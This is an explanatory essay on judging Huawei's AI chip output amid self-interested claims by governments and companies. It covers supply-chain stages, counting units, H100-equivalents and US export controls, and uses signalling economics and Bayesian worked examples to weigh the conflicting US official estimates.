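# Judging a rival country's AI chip progress when governments and companies have reasons to mislead

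## The quantities in dispute

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). The market-research firm IDC later put Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, 2026).

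AI chips are processors built for the huge volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the most. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it calls Ascend. The United States restricts what Nvidia may sell to China, so the number of chips China can make for itself now matters for policy as well as business. Huawei does not publish a regular count, so outside analysts estimate one from partial information, and many of the people who supply that information benefit from a high estimate or a low one. Some of the difficulty comes from the word "chip" itself, regardless of anyone's motives.

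### From design to server

Every AI chip begins as a design, a plan for billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and Nvidia designs its own, but both depend on other companies for most of the steps after design.

A foundry manufactures chips to other firms' designs, printing the patterns onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry states a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names two foundries, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. Huawei's main foundry is China's SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced printing machines because of US restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process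 for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million into the same area. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Flaws ruin some dies, and the share that work is the yield. Larger dies have lower yields because each has more area in which a flaw can occur. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip whose dies measure 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the same density of flaws would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. This is probably why Huawei moved to smaller compute dies. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two of roughly 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 series of 2026 has two of roughly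 400.

A compute die does arithmetic quickly but needs memory close by to keep it supplied with data. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking memory dies. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Huawei's 910C also used HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it from a stockpile that Chinese firms built before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began 2026 with very little HBM output. In Epoch AI's model, a smaller firm, XMC, makes about a tenth as much. One of Huawei's two 950 models, the 950PR, probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM.

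In packaging, an assembler sets the compute dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine connections, to make a finished chip. A single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several compute dies in one package. Nvidia relies on TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS. China has experienced packaging firms of its own, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, though Epoch AI does not say which of them assembles the Ascend. Packaging also has a yield, and a failed package wastes good dies and memory.

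The chips then go onto boards and into servers. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle final assembly and testing for Nvidia, while companies such as Dell and Supermicro build servers around its chips. Huawei sells its own complete systems, including the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks.

### What a number can count

Someone who talks about Huawei's "production" could have any of these stages in mind, and the figures for them differ a good deal.

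Capacity is the most loosely defined of these quantities. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would have room for 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that it could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of that capacity for them. It did not, because phone processors are smaller, yield better and made more business sense. A capacity figure therefore depends on what the speaker assumes about SMIC's other customers, and on whether the speaker means wafers or finished chips. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that Kessler spoke of Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips. IDC counted shipments instead.

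Dies can also pile up without becoming chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older, simpler 910Bs. But they put Huawei's shipments that year at 805,000 Ascends across both models, including some with TSMC dies. The shortfall was due to a lack of HBM. Counting dies and counting finished chips can therefore give very different impressions of the same year, even if both counts are accurate.

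Analysts who agree on the number of wafers can still disagree about how many chips were made in a calendar year, because production takes months. JP Morgan analysts estimated that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a fresh wafer into a packaged Ascend, against about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reproduced. On that estimate, a wafer started in June becomes a finished chip the following February.

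The numbers of chips finished and shipped are usually closer, but they still differ. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reported that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, with the rest presumably in stock. It can also be unclear what is being counted. The press account of IDC's data uses "cards" for the market as a whole and "chips" for Huawei, and one card (a circuit board that plugs into a server) may hold more than one chip.

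After shipment, a chip may sit unused until its building, electricity supply or the rest of its server is ready. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI had to consider whether the word meant delivered or operational. Even an operational chip may do little useful work. Its utilization, the share of its peak speed that goes to useful work in a real job, depends heavily on the software and on how quickly data arrives.

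### One batch of dies, several headlines

The two main Ascend chips of 2024 and 2025 show how much a total can depend on the unit counted. The 910B contains one compute die and the 910C contains two, and the TSMC dies could go into either chip. The table traces a hypothetical foundry delivery of a million working dies through packaging. It uses the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes and 16-gigabyte HBM stacks, with four for each 910B and eight for each 910C.

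| Quantity | All dies go into 910Bs | All dies go into 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Working compute dies | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Packages assembled | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Finished chips that work | 800,000 | 400,000 |

The same silicon and memory yield twice as many 910Bs as 910Cs, so a shift to 910Cs could look like a sharp drop in output to anyone who counted only chips.

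Something similar happened with the dies from TSMC. US government officials told the Washington think tank CSIS that Huawei held more than 2 million of them, enough for a million 910Cs. The figure comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, in a passage that a user of the industry forum SemiWiki copied out. Industry sources added that only about 75% of 910Cs were surviving packaging, which lowers the total to 750,000, so a headline could use any of these three numbers for the same stock of dies.

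Nvidia's figures can also be misread, because some count compute dies and others count finished packages. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 6 million Blackwell processors shipped outside China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so the figure was 3 million finished chips. The company also announced a server rack as the "NVL144", after its 144 dies, and later renamed it "NVL72", after its 72 packages. Comparing Huawei's packages with Nvidia's dies would double the apparent gap between the two companies.

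### H100-equivalents

Even a careful count of finished chips doesn't measure how powerful they are. According to IDC figures reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia shipped 678,000. The totals are similar, but IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted, and some are several times faster than others.

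Analysts often get round this by converting everything into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022:

*H100-equivalents = (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of the H100) × number of chips*

Peak speed here means trillions of arithmetic operations per second (TFLOPS). A chip works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, so the comparison has to use the same format for both chips. Epoch AI normally uses an 8-bit format, FP8, in which the H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no native FP8 mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in a 16-bit format, FP16, in which the H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS.

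The Ascend 910C is commonly quoted at 800 TFLOPS, compared with 989 for the H100, so 1,000 910Cs amount to about 810 H100-equivalents. A thousand 910Bs at 320 TFLOPS amount to about 320. The million dies in the table make either 800,000 finished 910Bs, worth about 259,000 H100-equivalents, or 400,000 finished 910Cs, worth about 324,000. The 910Cs therefore have more total computing power with half as many chips. Some of that advantage may be an artefact of the specifications, because published speeds for the 910B run from 280 to 400 TFLOPS depending on the variant. At 400, the two totals are equal.

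The same arithmetic reproduces Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascends, of which 1.07 million are from the 950 series (1,000 TFLOPS in FP8) and 430,000 are 910Cs. Each 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100 and each 910C as about 0.79 (at 780 TFLOPS, the lower of its two reported speeds), for a total of roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents. The newer 950 scores below the older 910C because the formula doesn't count its faster 4-bit performance, which reaches 2,000 TFLOPS.

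The choice of reference chip also affects the count. A million Ascend 950s are about 505,000 H100-equivalents, but about 148,000 "B300-equivalents" when measured against Nvidia's much newer B300 in the 4-bit format. In testimony to the US Senate in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The ratio between the two countries is more informative than Huawei's figure alone, which looks far smaller than it would in H100-equivalents.

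The measure leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the compute dies, which can matter more than arithmetic. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die and so get the same score, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second to and from memory and the 950PR only 1.6, a large difference when a model is writing out an answer word by word. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia would lead it by nearly 200 times in peak arithmetic and by 71 times in total memory bandwidth.

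H100-equivalents also leave out networking. A big AI job runs on many chips at once, and Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 of them in one fast network, where Nvidia's current racks join 72. Epoch AI considers networking Huawei's most competitive area. But Nvidia's software is far more mature, and software can greatly affect performance even on identical hardware. On one type of Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per processor with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's real performance is probably lower than its H100-equivalents suggest. That seems right for now, though it rests mainly on the software gap, which could narrow.

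### The export controls behind the argument

These totals matter to politicians because of US export controls. In August 2022 the US government began to require licences for exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, and in October 2023 it extended the requirement to chips such as the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for Chinese customers. Other rules restrict China's access to chipmaking machinery and, since December 2024, to HBM. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that Chinese firms are also barred from using foreign foundries such as TSMC to make advanced AI chips. Washington has tightened and then loosened its limits on Nvidia's sales. It imposed a licence requirement on the weaker H20 in April 2025, granted some licences that August, and licensed small amounts of the stronger H200 in February 2026. The first H200 shipments to China were officially disclosed at a congressional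 hearing in July, according to Legis1. Huawei's output is relevant to all of these decisions. If Huawei can make only a few chips, each Nvidia chip that reaches China adds a good deal to the country's computing power. If it can make plenty, the controls may mostly give it customers. Huang makes this complaint, saying the controls forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

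## What can be learned from a source with a stake in the answer

Huang's complaint carries more weight if Huawei can make plenty of chips, so he has a reason to describe Huawei as strong whether or not it is, though he may still be right. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a listener can learn from such a speaker, and a lot depends on whether the listener can check what the speaker says. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, divides most of this research into two families. In some models, speakers can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. In others, speakers can withhold facts but can't lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose.

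### When talk is free

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, started the work on cheap talk. Their model has one speaker, who knows some number, and one listener, who has to act on it. The speaker would like the listener to act as if the number were, say, somewhat higher than it is. The listener knows this and allows for it. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker never conveys the exact number. The speaker in effect divides the possible values into bands and reveals only which band the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' interests move closer together. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect steps in one of the proofs and repaired them. The theorem itself was right.)

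The simplest version of the model shows how much information gets through. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival's annual output is equally likely to be any number from zero to a million chips, and that each side's loss grows with the square of the error. If the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 100,000 too high, the speaker can credibly convey only whether output is below or above 300,000. On hearing "low", the listener estimates 150,000, the middle of the lower band, and on hearing "high", 650,000. A speaker who knows that output is exactly 300,000 would like the listener to believe 400,000, which is equally far from both estimates, so the speaker has no preference between the two words. Below 300,000 the speaker prefers "low", and above it "high". Three or more bands wouldn't work because the speaker would be tempted to claim the next band up.

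More generally, if *b* is the speaker's bias as a fraction of the whole range, the largest possible number of bands is the largest whole number *N* for which

*2N(N − 1)b < 1*

A bias of 50,000 allows three bands, with boundaries at about 133,000 and 467,000. With a bias of 250,000 or more, there is only one band and the listener learns nothing. The bands are also unequal in width. In the two-band case, "low" narrows the answer to a range of 300,000, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 700,000, so the statement that goes against the speaker's bias is more precise.

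The argument over Huawei meets few of the model's conditions. In the model, the listener knows the direction and size of the speaker's bias, and the speaker knows the true number. A US official may have only an intelligence estimate of Huawei's output. Huawei's executives presumably know the figure, but they address customers, Beijing and Washington at once, and may want each to believe something different. The model also assumes that speakers face no penalty for what they say, which is only roughly true here. A knowingly false statement to Congress can be a crime, and a company that exaggerates may lose customers when it fails to deliver. These risks make statements somewhat more informative than pure cheap talk, but speakers still have plenty of room to choose what to count in a way that flatters their case.

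### When the listener can check

Suppose a chip company can prove its annual output with audited records, and everyone knows it wants to look big. A company with very high output will publish. Observers will then infer that a silent company is not among the largest, which gives the next-largest companies a reason to publish too. The same reasoning continues downwards until only the smallest producers have nothing to gain from publishing. An observer who assumes that a silent company has the lowest possible output will end up close to the truth, even though the company is the only source.

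Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a listener can rely on sources with a stake in the answer. If the listener thinks strategically and understands both the subject and the parties' preferences, competition between sources may be unnecessary. For a less sophisticated or less informed listener, competition is not enough in general. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since each then has a reason to prove what the other would rather leave out. It also helps when the listener is trying to advance the parties' own welfare, which is unlikely to be the aim of a US official judging Huawei.

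Two of these conditions are particularly hard to meet with Huawei. Competition works only if the opposing party can produce the missing facts. Nvidia and the US Commerce Department may have opposed interests, but neither can publish Huawei's production records. A sceptical listener also has to know which answer Huawei would want to hide. Its failure to publish a regular count suggests low output if it wants to look strong, but high output if it wants to avoid further US restrictions, so scepticism doesn't help until the listener knows which motive matters more.

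The result is more useful for narrow claims that an opponent can test. If a company falsely says that a Chinese foundry made its chip, a rival with a sample and a good laboratory can disprove it, and the company has to consider that risk before making the claim.

### Two biased sources

A policymaker who can't check what either of two sources says may still learn from hearing both. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two experts who both know the truth and speak one after the other. The listener gains nothing from consulting the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but always gains from hearing both if their biases are opposed. A single round of statements never reveals everything the experts know, but allowing a rebuttal can.

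*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when a question has more than one unknown, two experts can reveal everything they know, however large their conflict of interest with the listener. An earlier draft (Battaglini, 1999) shows that full revelation is sometimes possible with a single unknown, but it requires the listener to hold contrived beliefs about what conflicting reports mean, and it fails if the experts have even a tiny chance of being mistaken.

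The method is to ask each source only about something it has no reason to distort. Suppose one source wants Huawei's total output to look high but doesn't care who made the dies, and another wants SMIC's share of the dies to look small but doesn't care about the total. The listener should ask the first source about SMIC's share and the second about the total, because neither gains by lying about that question. Most real sources care about some mixture of the two unknowns. The listener can then ask each source about a different combination of them, chosen so that the source's best available outcome is also the listener's. With quadratic losses, this means asking about the direction at right angles to the source's bias. The method fails if the two biases lie along the same line, as they do when two sources have exactly opposite interests.

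Battaglini's draft opens with a case from the political scientist David Austen-Smith. When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules supplied a great deal of information about health and the environment and almost none about the economy. Opponents argued almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. Both sides were selective, but the House still learned a good deal about both subjects.

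Battaglini assumes that each expert observes the truth and that the listener knows what each expert wants. His model also lets the unknowns take any value, whereas a chip count cannot fall below zero. Most outsiders who talk about Huawei have seen only fragments, often the same ones, and listeners can only guess at their aims. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson ran a laboratory experiment in which full revelation was theoretically possible, but they found it only in particular settings. Usually only part of the information got through. Senders exaggerated, and receivers used various rules of thumb. Battaglini's result is probably best used as a guide to which questions to ask which source.

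### Signals and indices

Foreign ministries have a similar problem when they interpret a rival state's behavior. The political scientist Robert Jervis addressed it in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) by distinguishing signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture that a dishonest state can make as easily as an honest one. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think the state would find it hard to manipulate. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes signals as "on the cheap" and indices as demanding too much of the actor, or being too integral to it, to be used that way. The distinction depends partly on what observers believe, and a state that learns which indices its rivals watch has a reason to manipulate them.

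A speech is close to a pure signal, because an executive can announce a million chips as cheaply as half a million.

Some parts of a prospectus, the document a company issues when it offers shares to the public, are harder to fake than others. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) begins with a share offering in which a company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by their bankers and an impressive demonstration of new technology. The audited statement deserves the most trust because an outsider has examined the accounts and false entries can bring legal trouble. The forecast can't yet be checked against actual sales. The demonstration may be genuine but show only the one task the product does well.

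A tender is a public invitation to suppliers to bid for a contract. It is more reliable evidence of what a buyer wants than a speech, because a buyer who asks for the wrong chip will attract the wrong bids. But a state-owned buyer may write a tender with official policy in mind, and a tender doesn't prove that anyone delivered the chips. For past sales, the audited accounts in a prospectus are better evidence.

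A dissected chip is the closest of the four sources to an index, because the structures on a die bear physical traces of the process that made them, and Huawei could not change those traces without making a different die. A teardown can establish who made a particular die and roughly how, but one chip is weak evidence of how many others exist. Huawei may also have some control over which chips reach outsiders first. The company has no publicly traded shares and therefore no prospectus for them, so speeches are the only one of the four sources likely to give its annual chip total outright.

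### Reasons to hide strength

States have reasons to hide their strength as well as exaggerate it, so assuming that everyone boasts is not a reliable correction. James Fearon explained both incentives in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fail because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. A state may bluff because looking stronger can get it better terms. But it may also hide its strength if disclosure would leave it militarily vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack, and it may hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

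Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* examines how states in a long peacetime rivalry decide whether to reveal secret military capabilities. Revealing one may bring political influence, but it also lets the rival start developing countermeasures. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival may not be able to respond effectively. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* considers how governments choose what to show and when, using American cases that include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. A government can give a misleading impression of its overall capabilities even if everything it reveals is true.

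Huawei has to describe its AI chips in order to sell them. Green and Long's argument applies better to the supply chain behind the chips. Washington can restrict a supplier once it learns that Huawei is using it, so Huawei has good reason to keep quiet about where it gets dies, memory and machinery. For example, publicity could have ended its supply of dies from TSMC. Showing off a finished server is safer, since US officials who learn its specifications can do little to change them.

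Chinese officials and Huawei's managers may have reasons to overstate or understate the total number of chips. A high figure might attract customers and persuade Washington that its export controls have failed, but it might also provoke tighter ones. A low figure might reassure Washington or strengthen a company's case for support from Beijing. Officials and managers may disagree about which effect matters most, and their preferences may change with the state of trade talks.

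### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a calculation. The listener begins with odds on two hypotheses and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the second is true)*

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company makes either about 800,000 or about 300,000 finished chips a year, and an analyst initially thinks the lower figure is twice as likely. The company's chief executive says in a speech that output is ample. The analyst judges that the executive would say this 90% of the time if output were high and 75% if it were low. Later, an independent supplier's audited accounts show that it sold the company enough interposers for about 800,000 chips. The analyst gives this a 60% chance if output is high and a 10%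 chance if it is low, since the company might have been stockpiling.

| Evidence | Probability if output is 800,000 | Probability if output is 300,000 | Likelihood ratio | Odds of high to low output | Chance of high output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| Speech | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 38% |
| Supplier's accounts | 60% | 10% | 6 | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |

The speech barely changes the analyst's estimate, even though the executive may be telling the truth, because the executive would say much the same thing whether output was high or low. The accounts change the estimate far more because such sales would be unlikely if output were low. If the accounts had shown no such sales, the likelihood ratio would have been 40% divided by 90%, or about 0.44, and the chance of high output would have fallen to about 21%.

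The executive's silence would have been more informative than the speech. The analyst assumes a 10% chance that the executive stays silent if output is high and a 25% chance if it is low. Silence would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which cuts the chance of high output from 33% to 17%. But this depends entirely on the executive's motives. If a strong producer often keeps quiet to avoid new sanctions, the chance of a speech might be only 50% under high output and still 75% under low output. The speech's likelihood ratio would then drop to 0.67, making the speech mild evidence of low output.

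Multiplying the ratios this way also assumes that, for any given level of true output, the speech doesn't affect the chance of seeing the accounts. That is reasonable when the accounts come from an independent supplier, but it wouldn't be reasonable for five news stories about the same speech. An analyst who counted each story as separate evidence would wrongly multiply five ratios of 1.2 together, get about 2.5, and raise the chance of high output to 55%.

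### Two rules of thumb

Few readers will do this arithmetic for every claim, and a common shortcut is to assume that the truth lies between the two sides. This works tolerably well when two informed sources lean in opposite directions and neither distorts the figure too much. But political opponents sometimes lean the same way on the number itself. Nvidia might stress Huawei's strength to argue for looser controls, an American politician might stress it to argue for tighter ones, and a Huawei salesperson might stress it to win an order. All three benefit from a high figure, so the truth could easily be below their lowest estimate.

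Splitting the difference also fails when both sides rely on the same mistaken source. Suppose true output is 800,000, but both sides start from an estimate of 500,000. One side lowers it to 400,000 and the other raises it to 650,000. The truth is outside that range, and the midpoint is 525,000, close to the original mistake. Taking the midpoint also rewards exaggeration, because a speaker who expects listeners to do so can move the answer further by doubling a claim than by making a modest, honest adjustment.

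Sometimes the midpoint between two figures doesn't measure anything. Kessler's ceiling and IDC's count average 506,000, which is neither a capacity nor a number of shipments.

The other rule, to believe statements against the speaker's interest, has better theoretical support. In the cheap-talk example above, a speaker who wanted a high estimate conveyed more by saying "low", and under Bayes' rule an admission is stronger evidence if the speaker would rarely make it when it was false. But the listener has to identify the speaker's interest correctly. When Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, says that Americans exaggerate the company's achievements, a customer might take this as a reluctant admission, while a US official might take it as an argument against further sanctions. Similarly, a US official who gives a low figure for Huawei may be resisting the temptation to raise an alarm, or may be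 defending controls that their own department administers.

An admission may provide no evidence if the motive behind it is uncertain. Suppose the chief executive of the company in the earlier example, which makes either 800,000 chips or 300,000, now says output is small. If the executive mainly wants to impress customers, the chance of that remark might be 30% with low output and 10% with high output, which favours low output by three to one. If the executive mainly wants to calm Washington, the chances might be 30% and 50%, which favours high output by five to three. An analyst who thinks the two motives equally likely, whatever the output, should average these chances. The average is 30% for both low and high output, so the remark should not change the analyst's odds.

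## What governments and chip companies have claimed

Kessler gave his ceiling of 200,000 chips when a congressman asked whether an earlier, looser remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was official. Six months later, a press report attributed a figure at least ten times higher to White House officials.

### The low figure from Washington

Lutnick made the remark at a Senate budget hearing on 4 June 2025, when Senator Chris Coons asked how many advanced chips China would make that year. "They say they're making them and they are not," Lutnick replied, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Coons mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000, and Lutnick thought the number was "probably closer to 200,000". Neither said what counted as an advanced chip. A moment earlier, Lutnick had put American output at 200,000 wafers and then confused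 wafers with chips, a serious mistake because one wafer holds dozens of AI dies.

News coverage left it unclear which chips Lutnick's figure counted. It included chips for smartphones as well as AI, according to a Bloomberg story summarized in TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). That can't be right if China makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year, as Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. If Lutnick meant anything precise, he must have meant AI chips alone.

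On 12 June Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether the figure was the government's formal position, and whether it covered only Huawei or all Chinese AI chips (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". His claim was narrower than Lutnick's because it covered one company's AI chips and set a ceiling. Kessler expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. In the same answer, quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, he warned against "a false sense of security" and said that China was "catching up quickly".

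Kessler was at the hearing to defend President Trump's request for $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Other agencies faced steep cuts at the time, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The request would have raised enforcement funding by 133%, according to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes congressional hearings. Both parts of Kessler's answer helped the request, because a low figure for Huawei suggests that the controls work and a warning that China is catching up suggests that the bureau needs more staff. Both parts could also be true, and an official who sincerely believed them would have asked for the same money.

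The low figure also suited the policy at the time. On the day Kessler testified, Lutnick told Fox Business that selling China the most advanced American chips had never been "on the table", according to Bloomberg's *China Having Advanced Chips 'Never on The Table,' Lutnick Says* (2025).

The Commerce Department didn't publish the method behind Kessler's total, so outsiders could only compare it with other figures. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025. Some of the gap may exist because the newspaper counted chips made with stockpiled TSMC dies and Kessler didn't.

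### The high figure

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25% surcharge paid to the US government, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cited one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump had concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. The same person said officials had considered everything from a complete ban to flooding the Chinese market to overwhelm Huawei.

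The same person said that officials expected Huawei to be able to produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. The article notes that earlier reports had put Huawei's plan for the year at 600,000. Officials also judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, though the Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips.

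If "a few million" means two million or more, the expected output was at least ten times Kessler's ceiling. Two million 910Cs would need four million working dies and 16 million stacks of HBM, not counting losses in packaging.

Some of the increase could have an innocent explanation. Kessler's figure was for 2025, and the December figure was for 2026. "Capable of producing" may describe capacity rather than expected output, and officials may have decided that 200,000 was too low. Huawei would need to grow only about threefold to get from the Wall Street Journal's 800,000 to a few million.

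In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that three chip plants for Huawei were under construction, one of which could start production by the end of the year and the others in 2026. Together they would produce more than SMIC's existing comparable lines, and SMIC itself planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, which summarized the report, cautioned that these plans depended on access to foreign machinery and on rapid gains in yield. Memory was a more obvious difficulty, since CXMT was still testing samples of its HBM3 and hoped to launch it in 2026. Officials who looked mainly at factory plans could have arrived at an estimate of a few million in good faith, but they would have had to be optimistic about memory.

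CloudMatrix is harder to count as new evidence, because SemiAnalysis had published a detailed comparison of it with the NVL72 on 16 April 2025, almost two months before Kessler testified. The change between June and December was probably in how much importance officials gave the system.

The high figure suited the new policy, as the low figure had suited the old one, because H200 sales matter less if Huawei can already supply millions of good chips. It isn't clear whether officials raised their estimate and then changed the policy, or settled on the policy and then found the higher estimate persuasive. The two figures may also have come from different people. Kessler spoke on the record for the Commerce Department, while the December account came from a single anonymous source describing what White House officials thought.

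Other officials gave reasons that did not depend on Huawei being strong. They told Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, that the sales would keep Chinese firms "hooked" on American technology about 18 months behind the state of the art, and slow the development of Chinese alternatives. They also said that too few H200s would be sold to help Chinese firms compete with American ones abroad. But sales too small to matter abroad may also be too small to take many customers from Huawei. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that within a week David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the policy, doubted that it would work. Sacks cited news reports that China was turning down the H200 in favour of its own chips.

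Officials have been more exact about things their own department can count. In April 2026 Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The Commerce Department licenses those sales, so it would probably know. Kessler's prepared testimony for a hearing that July, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), asked to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million but gave no new estimate of Huawei's output.

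### Moolenaar's request for the evidence

Members of both parties in Congress have questioned the basis for these decisions. In July 2025, after the administration reversed itself on H20 sales, Democrats on the House committee that studies competition with China wrote to the Commerce Department. They cited the Kessler hearing and said they no longer had confidence in the "rigorous, evidence-based" process that the law requires (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

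The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Lutnick on 12 December, four days after the H200 announcement, asking for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence and analysis behind the decision (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He argued that officials were wrong to compare single systems, because AI development depends on a country's total computing power. One CloudMatrix may outperform one NVL72, he wrote, but China remained far behind in total computing power. He added that foreign companies had made the 910C's main components, so it was "far from clear" that China could produce the chip at scale by itself.

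Moolenaar opposed the sales and chose evidence to match, and some of his letter's footnotes are weak. The letter claims that Huawei "has been quick to argue" that the 910C is a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but it cites a Reuters story whose headline has Huawei's chief executive, Ren, saying that the United States exaggerates the company's achievements. A short version of the story, *US exaggerating Huawei's AI chip achievements* (Lee, 2025), contains nothing that supports the claim. A longer account of the same interview, *Huawei CEO Says Chips Lag Nvidia's but Touts Workarounds*, partly supports it, because Ren describes results comparable to Nvidia's. But he was talking about many chips working together, and said that the individual chips were a generation behind. Moolenaar also cites the Reuters story for the statement that Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips, which the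 story does support.

In another footnote, Moolenaar cites the investment website AInvest for the claim that Huawei's planned 910D was a step backward, and he treats this as a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories could not match the 910C. The Wall Street Journal had described the 910D as Huawei's most advanced AI chip. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap would have been better evidence. Moolenaar's main argument, about total computing power, does not depend on either footnote, and the request for the government's analysis was reasonable whoever was right about Huawei.

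### What Huawei has said about itself

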